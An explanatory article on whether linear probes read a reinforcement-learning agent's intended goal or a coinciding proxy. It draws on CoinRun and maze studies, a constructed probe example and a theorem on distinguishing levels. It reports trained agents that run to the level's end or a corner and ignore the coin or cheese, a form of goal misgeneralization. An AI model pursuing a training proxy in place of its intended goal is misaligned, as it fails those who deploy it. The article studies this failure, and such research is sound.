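# Testing Whether a Probe Reads an Agent's Goal or a Feature That Coincides With It

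## How to tell apart two features that coincide in training

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent receives an observation at each step, such as the pixels of a video game, and takes an action. It sometimes also receives a reward, which is a number. Over many rounds of play, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agents discussed here are neural networks with two outputs. The policy, or actor, chooses the action. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to work out which actions went better than expected.

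Between the observation and the outputs the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations. To find out what information these numbers carry, researchers often train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some label from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the usual form:

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, W is a set of weights and b a constant, both fitted on labelled examples, and ŷ is the prediction. If the label is a number, g leaves its input unchanged. If the label is a category, g turns scores into class probabilities. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present in h. Low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

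Suppose the label is the place the agent is supposed to reach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained another agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. The intended goal is what the agent is rewarded for in training, which here is reaching the coin or the cheese. The end of the level and the corner are proxies, which are features that coincide with the intended goal in training but not necessarily elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent mostly ran on to the end of the level without it. This is goal misgeneralization, in which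 an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

To anticipate this failure by looking inside the network, a researcher might train a probe to predict the coin's position, test it on new levels of the same kind, and get a nearly perfect score. But in those levels the coin is always where the level ends, so the labels for the two positions are identical. A probe trained to find the coin and a probe trained to find the wall at the end would be the same probe under different names. Levels like these are coincident data. A coin probe can be right about the coin and wrong about the wall only on decorrelated data, meaning levels in which the two positions vary independently.

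### A constructed example

Let c be the coin's position and w the wall's position, each measured from its average and scaled to a variance of 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network's activations contain just two numbers, c and 3w, so both positions are linearly present and the wall's has three times the amplitude. A probe multiplies the first number by a and the second by b, so its output is a·c + 3b·w.

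In training c = w, the output is (a + 3b)·c, and a perfect fit requires only that a + 3b = 1. Infinitely many probes satisfy this. One of them (a = 1, b = 0) reads nothing but the coin, and another (a = 0, b = 1/3) reads nothing but the wall. Ordinary fitting procedures settle on small weights, either because the researcher adds a penalty on large ones or because gradient descent started from zero ends up there anyway. The smallest a² + b² on the line a + 3b = 1 is at a = 0.1, b = 0.3. The sum of squares there is 0.10, against 0.11 for the pure wall probe and 1 for the pure coin probe. The fitted probe therefore outputs

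0.1c + 0.9w

The coin probe makes no errors on coincident data. On decorrelated data, its error against the coin is 0.9w − 0.9c, which has a mean square of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. Its error against the wall is 0.1c − 0.1w, which has a mean square of only 0.02. Always guessing the average position, without using the activations, would give a mean squared error of 1, so the coin probe is less accurate at locating the coin than a constant guess.

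The activations still contain the coin's exact position as a separate number. A probe fitted on decorrelated data would find a = 1, b = 0 and make no error. A probe both trained and tested on decorrelated data is called a reference probe, and it shows how well the feature can be read at all. Without one, a reader could mistake the figure of 1.62 for proof that the network does not encode the coin's position.

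If the coin instead has three times the wall's amplitude, the same procedure yields 0.9c + 0.1w, with an error of 0.02 against the coin. The probe now passes on decorrelated data, even though the agent treats both features as before. In general, if the wall has k times the coin's amplitude, the wall's share of the probe's output is k²/(1 + k²).

Linear probes can favour the higher-variance feature outside the toy example too. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derived this effect for linear classifiers with small weights in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The penalty for relying on a direction in activation space is divided by the variance of the data along that direction, so the classifier favours high-variance directions. In a synthetic test, they scaled up a spurious feature fivefold and let it agree with the true label in 90% of training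 examples, and the fitted classifier relied on it. Whitening the data first, so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated, made the classifier much more robust without requiring labels for the spurious feature.

Whitening needs some examples in which the two features disagree. If c = w in every example, the activations (c, 3w) lie on a single line, so whitening can't rescale one feature relative to the other, and the probe again comes out as 0.1c + 0.9w. Holstege and colleagues' theorem about whitening accordingly assumes a correlation strictly below 1.

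In the constructed case, a single level with the coin away from the wall is enough to force b = 0, because the data contain no noise. A probe trained on real activations needs more such examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe fitted for the widest possible margin can put weight on a correlated feature even when the target feature alone would give 100% accuracy. This happens if the correlated feature also correctly sorts the examples nearest the boundary between the classes.

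Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured the size of the effect in language models. One set of probes had to read from the activations whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In the training texts the verdict on the food agreed with the verdict on the service 90% of the time. Klein then took edited reviews in which only the food verdict had changed. Among the probes that were statistically tied for best accuracy on one of the models, this moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. Training on decorrelated texts mostly removed the systematic shift. A further comparison in the same paper seems to me the most telling for present purposes

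Whether a reviewer writes in the first person has nothing to do with sentiment in ordinary reviews, but the sentiment probes learned to rely on it because their own training data linked the two.

Other studies report similar cases. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested reach close to 100% accuracy by relying on the prompt's format. The researchers tried to fix this by pooling the data so that both formats occur under both labels, which is a form of decorrelated training.

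### The agent's training data and the probe's training data

"Trained on coincident data" can describe the agent or the probe, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes the original model's training dataset from the probe's, and notes that a probe's score depends on both datasets as well as on the model and the probe. Each dataset can independently be coincident or decorrelated, which gives four experiments, all with decorrelated test levels.

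| | Probe trained on coincident data | Probe trained on decorrelated data (reference probe) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained on coincident data** | Which feature does a probe pick up when neither the agent's reward nor the probe's labels separate the two? | Does the network hold the intended goal as a feature of its own, although its reward never required that? |
| **Agent trained on decorrelated data** | Does the probe go wrong even on a network that had to track the intended goal? | How well can this kind of probe read the intended goal under the best conditions? |

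An auditor who has only the original training levels has to use an agent and a probe that were both trained where the two features coincide. If that probe scores badly, there are at least two possible explanations: the network doesn't represent the feature, or the probe learned to read a different one. Testing the reference probe on the same agent distinguishes between them. If the reference probe finds the coin, the network represents the coin, and the first probe scored badly because of its training data.

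The cell with a decorrelated agent and a coincident probe is a control, and it is the one experimenters are most likely to leave out. In the constructed example, the result depended only on the amplitudes, not on how the agent came by its activations. The wall may well have a large amplitude even in an agent that always goes for the coin, because the agent still has to avoid running into things. If the coincident probe fails on this agent too, its failure on the other agent is not evidence of goal misgeneralization.

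Experiments on image classifiers show that a linear probe can recover a feature the network ignores. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) built pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, such as a 7 or a 9, in the bottom half. The two halves agreed in every training picture. The trained network relied entirely on the top half, and its accuracy at classifying the bottom half was 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures. They then used balanced data to fit a linear classifier to the network's last convolutional layer, and it recovered the bottom half with high accuracy. The same held when the bottom half showed clothes. The method failed for photographs of cars and trucks, where the halves differed most in difficulty, but it worked there too when 1% of the network's training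 pictures were mismatched.

So a network can still represent a feature that has no effect on its output, but it can also lose the feature. In the synthetic experiments of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), the more predictive an easy feature was, the worse a harder one could be decoded, and small nonlinear networks trained on 2,048 examples did not recover the harder feature either. A reference probe may therefore fail because the feature is absent, although a single failed linear probe does not establish that.

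Because the coin is visible on the screen, a reference probe might succeed by reading it from activations that do little more than pass the picture along. The raw-observation baseline, the same kind of probe trained on the input itself, checks for this. In one maze task described in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a probe for distance to the goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it was trained on the raw goal coordinates, a random projection of them or a learned representation. Even if a probe can read a feature, the policy may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probes as a source of hypotheses, to be confirmed by intervening on the network. Whether the network has a goal at all is a separate question.

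### Three ways to break the coincidence

Decorrelated data do not come for free, and experimenters have made the features come apart in different ways. They can place the coin at random, set the coin against the proxy, or take one of the two away. The constructed probe, 0.1c + 0.9w, behaves differently under each:

| Test levels | Probe's output | Squared error against the coin | Squared error against the wall |
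|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident (c = w) | c | 0 | 0 |
| Random placement | 0.1c + 0.9w | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| Full reversal (w = −c) | −0.8c | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| Wall removed (w = 0) | 0.1c | 0.81 | no wall |
| Coin removed (c = 0) | 0.9w | no coin | 0.01 |

**Random placement** puts the test coin anywhere the agent can reach, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun. It is the natural choice for probes because the same levels can be used to train a reference probe and to score every other probe. It is rather inefficient as a test of behaviour, because in many random levels the coin lies on the agent's way and an agent that ignores coins will pick it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues had to estimate how often this happens by counting how often the agent hit an invisible coin.

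Random placement also breaks only the correlations that involve the object moved. When the coin is placed at random, "the wall at the end" and "as far right as possible" still coincide, and a probe or a policy could be tracking either. Klein raises the same concern about language models, where a probe that is insensitive to one named feature may be sensitive to others that nobody varied.

**Conflict levels** are levels in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy require different actions. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose by colour or by shape. The agent's behaviour on each conflict level shows which of the two it pursues, but these levels can mislead when they are the only test of a probe. When the correlation is fully reversed, a score equal to the negative of the wall's position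 predicts the coin perfectly. Klein makes this point about the corresponding test on text, and calls it a stress test rather than a measure of validity.

Putting two features in conflict also shows only which one has more influence on the output at the strengths the experimenter chose. In the best-known case, from image recognition, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that standard networks mostly classified the images by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture had an advantage because it covered the background as well as the object. They add that a forced choice between two cues doesn't measure how much the network relies on either one in ordinary pictures.

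**Removing** a feature tests directly whether a model depends on it. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on CoinRun images with and without a visible coin. Burgert and colleagues altered photographs, blurring away texture or shuffling patches to destroy shape. One standard network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape, and they concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

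Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that when blurring and shuffling images reduce accuracy by different amounts, the larger drop may just mean that one operation destroyed more of what distinguishes the categories. They replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion and compared it with blur at equal estimated damage. All five of the convolutional networks they tested then lost more accuracy from blur, which points to reliance on texture after all. Their damage scale rests on hand-made image features and might be off, but a conclusion that reverses with the calibration is unreliable. The same problem applies to comparing the effects of deleting a coin and deleting a wall, since the damage from those deletions is no easier to equate.

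Removal has a second weakness, which is that the network still processes the blank as input. Kirichenko and colleagues note that when they blacked out the digit in the top half, the network could take the empty space for a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Removal can also make a probe look better than it is. In the table, the probe outputs 0.1c when the wall is removed. Its squared error is poor, but it ranks the levels correctly by coin position, so a researcher who scored it by correlation would call it a perfect coin probe.

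Random placement is therefore the most reliable of the three methods for judging a probe, with conflict levels and removals as supplements. Conflict levels are the clearest test of what an agent does.

### Distinguishing levels and Theorem 1

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the agent's side of the problem. It defines when a level gives an agent any reason to prefer the intended goal to the proxy, and proves what can go wrong when such levels are rare. The notation below is slightly simplified.

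- θ is a level: one complete layout, with its walls, starting point and cheese.
- π is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state of each level.
- R is the reward function of the intended goal, and R̃ that of the proxy.
- V(π, θ) is the expected return of π in level θ under R. It adds up the rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. Ṽ(π, θ) is the same sum under R̃.
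- Λ is a probability distribution over levels, and V(π, Λ) is the average return over levels drawn from it.

A level is *proxy non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes Ṽ in it also maximizes V. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for maximizing the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C ≥ 0, if some policy that maximizes Ṽ falls more than C short of the best possible V. The full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing" because other policies that maximize Ṽ may also do well on V.

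Their maze has the cheese in the top left corner, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. Such a level is non-distinguishing, because the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese. If the cheese is in another reachable square, the level is distinguishing, because a policy can walk to the corner and stay there until time runs out. If walls cut the cheese off, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn the reward.

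Some distinguishing levels are not conflict levels, although every conflict level is distinguishing at C = 0. Suppose the corner is walled off and the cheese is within reach. Every policy is then equally good for the proxy, including those that never touch the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. It is not a conflict level because an agent can take the cheese without giving up anything at the corner.

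A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a change from a training distribution Λ_train to a deployment distribution Λ_deploy that raises the share of C-distinguishing levels from α to β. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case has α near 0 and β near 1. Because real training never finds the exact optimum, a policy counts as near-optimal in training if V(π, Λ_train) is within an optimization tolerance ε of the maximum.

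Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is near-optimal in training under the intended goal and exactly optimal for the proxy in deployment, but whose intended return in deployment is more than βC below the best achievable.

The proof builds the policy level by level, which is possible because a policy may behave differently in each level. In every C-distinguishing level it takes one of the proxy-optimal behaviours that lose more than C. In every other level it takes any proxy-optimal behaviour, and there, by definition, this is also optimal for the intended goal. So the policy can lose return only in distinguishing levels. Write V* for the best achievable return. In training the worst it can do in distinguishing levels is to earn 0 where V* is at most 1, and they make up a share α, which gives

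V(π, Λ_train) ≥ V*(Λ_train) − α ≥ V*(Λ_train) − ε

In deployment it loses more than C in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share β, so the average loss exceeds βC.

As a made-up example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), the tolerance ε is 0.02, and every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.5. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.5 in deployment. If α = 0, as in the fully coincident training of Langosco and colleagues, the condition holds even for ε = 0. Perfect optimization doesn't rule out the proxy in that case, because pursuing the proxy scores as well as pursuing the goal in training.

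The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but whether training will find it depends on which solutions the network and the algorithm are biased towards. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training on the corner maze kept producing agents that pursued the corner until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually lay with the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent agents from pursuing the proxy. These thresholds are consistent with the theorem, but it does not predict them because the effective ε of such a training run is unknown.

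The theorem also doesn't describe the policy's activations. The policy receives the whole level as input, including the cheese, and may compute the cheese's position and ignore it, or never compute it. Both versions would earn the same reward in training and fail in the same way in deployment, so telling them apart requires a probe.

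## CoinRun: the coin and the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to test whether game-playing agents can cope with levels they have never seen. At the time, researchers mostly trained and tested their agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorizing them. In CoinRun, a program generates each level from a random seed. The level ends when the character takes the coin, hits an obstacle such as a buzzsaw or a moving enemy, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

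CoinRun's test levels came from the same generator as its training levels, so the coin was at the far right there too. An agent that ran for the right-hand wall would have scored as well as one that ran for the coin, so researchers could not have told the two apart by their scores, even though the benchmark was designed to measure generalization.

### A feature that detects coins

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues published a detailed analysis of an agent trained on such levels. Its network is tiny by current standards. It takes one 64 × 64 image at a time as input and has no memory. It has five convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. The last layer has ten outputs, one for the critic's value estimate and nine for the possible actions. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level, discounted slightly for the time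 it will take. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed around one level in 200.

Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third convolutional layer, where they found the features easiest to interpret. A convolutional layer consists of channels, which are parallel grids of activations. Each channel applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image, and this layer has 32 of them. To find out which ones mattered to the critic, the researchers used attribution, a family of methods that divide an output among the activations that produced it. Write A for the layer's activations on a given image and F for the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is V = F(A). Their method, called integrated gradients, computes

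attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The procedure scales the activations up from zero to their actual values, measures along the way how sensitive the value estimate is to each activation, averages those sensitivities, and multiplies each average by the activation itself. The results add up to V − F(0), the difference between the actual value estimate and the one the network would give if the whole layer were at zero.

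This yields a number for every channel at every position, which is too many to read. The researchers collected the attributions from a few thousand images in a large table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the table with a handful of non-negative combinations of channels. This method requires non-negative entries, so they first split the positive and negative parts of the attributions into separate rows. Each combination came out close to a single channel. They named these features by looking at the image patches that activated each one most strongly.

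One feature picked out coins, and coins mostly received positive attribution. The critic's value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step with no coin in view, because the network had misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

Two details in the same analysis leave open whether this agent was after the coin. The false coin happened to be next to a wall, as real coins always were. Hilton and colleagues also pointed out that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Similarly, any weights with a + 3b = 1 fitted the training data of the constructed probe in the previous section.

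The researchers checked their interpretation of the obstacle features by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature from the input to the next layer, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible, so the edited network must still have had another way to detect them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left. They reported no such edit for coins, and its result would have been hard to interpret on the original levels, because an agent that can't see coins but runs to the wall still finishes the level.

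### What the agents did when the coin moved

The following year, Koch, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and reported the results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. Their own agents, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, mostly ran past it. So did the network that Hilton and colleagues had published. That network therefore had a coin feature with positive attribution even though its policy ignored coins.

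The claim that the agent "mostly ran past" the coin needs a number, but a plain count of collected coins is misleading because it includes coins collected by accident. Langosco and colleagues used invisible coins to estimate these accidental captures. Invisible coins make a good baseline because the agent, the kind of level, and the agent's skill at jumping and dodging all stay the same. An agent that seeks coins should collect clearly more visible coins than invisible ones.

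Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed visible coins almost as often as invisible ones. The small difference might reflect a weak attraction to coins, or it might be noise.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the levels. They counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin, since only the latter are goal misgeneralization. Random coins in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, by about a factor of three according to one early reader of the results. That reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck somewhat more often as the share of random coins grew, so the total score improved by less than the drop in misgeneralization alone would have produced. Under Theorem 1 on rare distinguishing levels, an agent can keep pursuing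 the proxy when such levels are rarer than the optimization tolerance, but the theorem does not predict so large an effect at 2%.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm (V-MPO instead of PPO) and a network that has memory. They averaged results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the agent earned nearly the same reward on new levels whether or not the coin was visible. So the failure does not depend on one algorithm or on a lack of memory.

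Shah and colleagues also varied the training levels, but they placed the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% of every level instead of scattering it over the whole level in a few. An agent trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level. In their *coinrun videos*, it goes for the coin wherever it is, while the agent trained with the coin at the end runs there and stays until time runs out. I would not compare the 20% with Langosco and colleagues' 2%, because in most of Shah and colleagues' training levels the coin was at least a little way from the wall, so the agent could lose reward by running past it. Together, the experiments show that a modest departure from perfect coincidence can be enough for an agent to learn to pursue the coin, whether the coin is moved far in a few levels or slightly in most.

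A third group's result looks quite different at first. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected 59.13% of them. A crude baseline program, which randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together, collected 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points isn't luck, because with 50,000 levels it is more than ten times its standard error.

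Skill could still explain the difference, because a trained agent dies and gets stuck less often than a program that presses buttons at random, and an agent that gets further will bump into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think that skill plausibly explains the whole difference. Their random baseline can't show whether it does, because it changes both the interest in coins and the ability to survive, whereas the invisible-coin baseline changes only the interest in coins. They note that their scores are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

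One of their example levels is more persuasive than the averages. The agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it. The coin is visible behind the agent, and getting it is the only thing left to do in the level, but the agent doesn't turn around.

The rest of their paper concerns a proprietary method called ACE, which bears on how much information it takes to separate the two features. ACE uses images labelled by whether they led to reward in the original levels, along with unlabelled images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It constructs two candidate reward functions that agree on the original levels but differ on the new ones. One corresponded to the coin and the other to the right-hand end. A person then only has to say which of two pictures shows success. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, compared with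 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates. The unlabelled images separated the coin from the wall, which the labels alone did not, and choosing between the two took one bit of human judgement. ACE used images rather than a network's activations, but a researcher with unlabelled levels in which the two features are decorrelated could try the same with a pair of probes.

### The critic valued the wall and the policy went through it

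Hilton and colleagues had traced the critic's value estimates to the coin, but the policy controls the character. The critic might have assigned value to coins without the policy learning from it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin, taken at different stages of the level. The coin had no discernible effect on the average estimate. It could still have raised the estimate in some scenes and lowered it in others, but the result rules out a critic whose estimates reliably rise when a coin is visible.

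The critic responded to the wall at the end of the level. The researchers had also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the value estimate. The end wall stood out on these maps, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws showed up only occasionally. The researchers treated the maps with caution because the signs of the influences were often hard to interpret, and the maps alone did not rule out that the coin mattered too.

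Moving the coin cannot show whether the agent is heading for the wall or simply heading right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it and carried on in all 114 cases, although the critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. If the policy had been directed toward the position with the highest estimate, the agent would have stopped there.

So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The critic's proxy was closeness to the wall, which in training coincided with closeness to the coin. The actor's proxy was moving right, which in training always led to the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

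The training method makes this kind of mismatch possible. The policy doesn't consult the critic when it acts. Only the training algorithm does, and in the simplest version it scores an action as

r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. On the training levels a step to the right usually brings the wall closer, so V goes up and the training algorithm makes that step more likely in future. A policy that has learned "go right" and one that has learned "go to the wall" receive the same corrections, since no training level has anything beyond the wall. After training the critic could be deleted without changing a single action.

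This complicates any attempt to find the agent's goal with a probe. In the networks of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and the critic share all the convolutional layers and separate after them. A probe on the shared layers might locate the wall perfectly, even on decorrelated levels, because the critic uses that information. That result would not show that the policy is steering towards the wall. To find out which output uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the value estimate and the action probabilities separately. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines more generally how the two differ, using Procgen, the collection of games that includes a later version of CoinRun.

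In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used the same idea of editing one object and reading the critic, but got a very different result. They trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which the player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. They edited each game state into four versions, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe, and left out states in which the agent could have made the pickaxe on the spot. The critic gave its highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

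A critic can therefore learn more than that a valuable object is in view. The difference from CoinRun most likely comes from the training data. In ordinary play, a Crafter agent comes across diamonds before it has the pickaxe and carries the pickaxe when no diamond is around, so the game itself decorrelates the two. The critic still seems to rely on a proxy where Crafter separates two things less well. For example, the agent has no memory of which rewards it has already collected, but a full inventory usually means that most of them are gone. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes for 89.1% of the pairs. These tests covered only the critic, and the CoinRun result is a reason to run them on the policy as well.

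### Hilton's reply

Before the test with 950 images, Koch and colleagues tried to explain the agent's behaviour by applying Hilton's tools to levels with randomly placed coins. In those levels, the coin mostly no longer received positive attribution. They also recomputed the features on those levels. None of the new features detected coins regardless of context, and several responded to a mixture, such as coins and buzzsaws, or coins and coloured ground. They described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

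Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but had several objections to the interpretability part.

Hilton's network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the character's speed in two grey squares in the top left corner of the image. The levels with random coins came from the Procgen version, which has no such squares, so the images differed from the training data in more than the coin's position. This could matter for the coin feature in particular, because Hilton had found that the feature also responded strongly to one of those squares when the character was moving right at full speed.

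Another objection was that Koch and colleagues had used the new levels both to choose which directions in activation space to look at and to compute the attributions. The original coin direction might still have carried some value on the new levels, but too little for the factorization to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on the original levels and computing the attributions on the new ones. The example patches were also a weak guide to the features, because they show only the cases that activate a feature most. A feature that gives coins a small weight may therefore have coins in nearly all of its examples.

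The coin signal may be weaker either because the lower part of the network responds less to a coin in an unfamiliar place or because the upper part makes less use of that response. Hilton expected a mixture of both and thought it would be worth checking.

To see why attribution alone can't distinguish them, let Δs be the amount by which a coin raises the coin feature's activation, and let g be the rise in the value estimate per unit of that activation. To a first approximation, the coin's effect on the value estimate is the product Δs × g. Here are some made-up numbers:

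| | Rise in the feature (Δs) | Value per unit (g) | Effect on the value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 1 | 3 points | 3 points |
| Coin moved, feature fires less | 0.1 | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Coin moved, critic uses it less | 1 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The last two rows describe different networks with the same attribution. Langosco and colleagues later compared images with and without a coin. This avoids having to choose feature directions, but it still measures only the product.

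An experiment to separate the two could use the original version of the game, so that only the coin's position changes, and fix the coin direction using the original levels. It would then compare pairs of images that are identical except for the coin, with the coin at the end of the level in some pairs and in the middle in others. The difference in the feature's activation within each pair is Δs. If Δs is much smaller when the coin is in the middle, the lower part of the network is at least partly responsible.

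The next step is an activation swap, in which the researcher replaces some activations with those the network computed on another image. Here, the researcher records the coin feature's activations around a coin at the end of a level and substitutes them for the same feature's activations around a coin in the middle. The feature is then as active as it was in training. If the value estimate rises by its usual amount, the critic still uses the feature, which had been firing less. If the estimate hardly moves, the critic makes less use of the feature in that setting. As a control, the researcher would swap in activations from a patch with no coin, to check whether any disturbance changes the estimate. The researcher should also measure how the same swaps change the action probabilities, since the critic and the policy gave different results in the other tests.

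The upper part of the network may be involved. During training the coin is always ahead of the character, and the character is always in the centre of the picture, so coins never appear in the left half. The convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere and could in principle detect a coin there. But the dense layers above them have separate weights for each position, and the weights for the left half were never trained on coins. Once the agent has run past a coin, the coin appears in that half. The experiment should therefore treat coins ahead of the character and coins behind it as separate cases.

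### Attribution compared with probes

Hilton and colleagues used only feature attribution to study the coin and did not train a probe. They found the coin direction without labels, by looking for what influenced the critic, and then named it by eye. So there is no accuracy figure to compare with a reference probe or a raw-observation baseline. One advantage of attribution over a probe is that it concerns what an output depends on as well as what information is present.

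Coincident data causes almost the same problem here. On the original levels, every patch containing a coin comes from the end of a level, so a person who names a feature after looking at these patches can't tell a coin detector from a detector of coins beside walls, just as a fitting procedure can't tell two identical sets of labels apart. Hilton's objection to recomputing the features also applies. Keeping the original direction and testing it on new levels corresponds to testing a probe trained on coincident data, while choosing new directions on the new levels is closer to training a reference probe. A researcher who does one and reports it as the other will draw the wrong conclusion about what happened to the feature.

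Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closer to using a probe. They took a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and paired it with an expert, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. They then trained a small helper policy, also on levels with randomly placed coins, to decide at each step which of the two should act. One version of the helper received the raw image, while another received only the activations of the agent's penultimate layer, the last set before its choice of action.

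The helper that saw the image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that read the agent's activations called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges and apparently regardless of where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

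The comparison is structured much like one between a reference probe and a raw-observation baseline. Both helpers trained on decorrelated levels, and only the one with access to the image tracked the coin. But the researchers rewarded the helpers for good results, not for locating the coin. Many coins in the training levels lay on ledges, so a helper that couldn't easily see coins could do very well by calling for help near ledges, and both helpers did better than the expert alone. The comparison therefore makes it likely that the coin was hard to read from those activations, but doesn't show that it was missing from them.

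The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. A policy that only runs right and avoids obstacles needs little information about the coin just before it picks an action, and that information may well be gone by then. Hilton's coin feature was much earlier, in the third of five convolutional layers. Training a separate probe at each layer to predict the coin's position on levels with randomly placed coins would show whether and where the information is lost.

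## Probes for the cheese in three maze networks

Trinh and colleagues had to infer from a helper's behaviour how much information about the coin a CoinRun agent's activations contain. Training a probe to locate the object is more direct. Two researchers have done this in a maze game, using networks that differed in how closely the object and the proxy coincided during training.

In this Procgen game, a mouse earns a reward by reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which opens a wall only if the squares on either side are not yet connected. Exactly one route therefore joins any two squares, so a mouse that takes a wrong turn has to go back.

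Normally the cheese is placed at random in the maze. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner throughout training, then placed it at random for the test, and the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the upper right, with sides ranging from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

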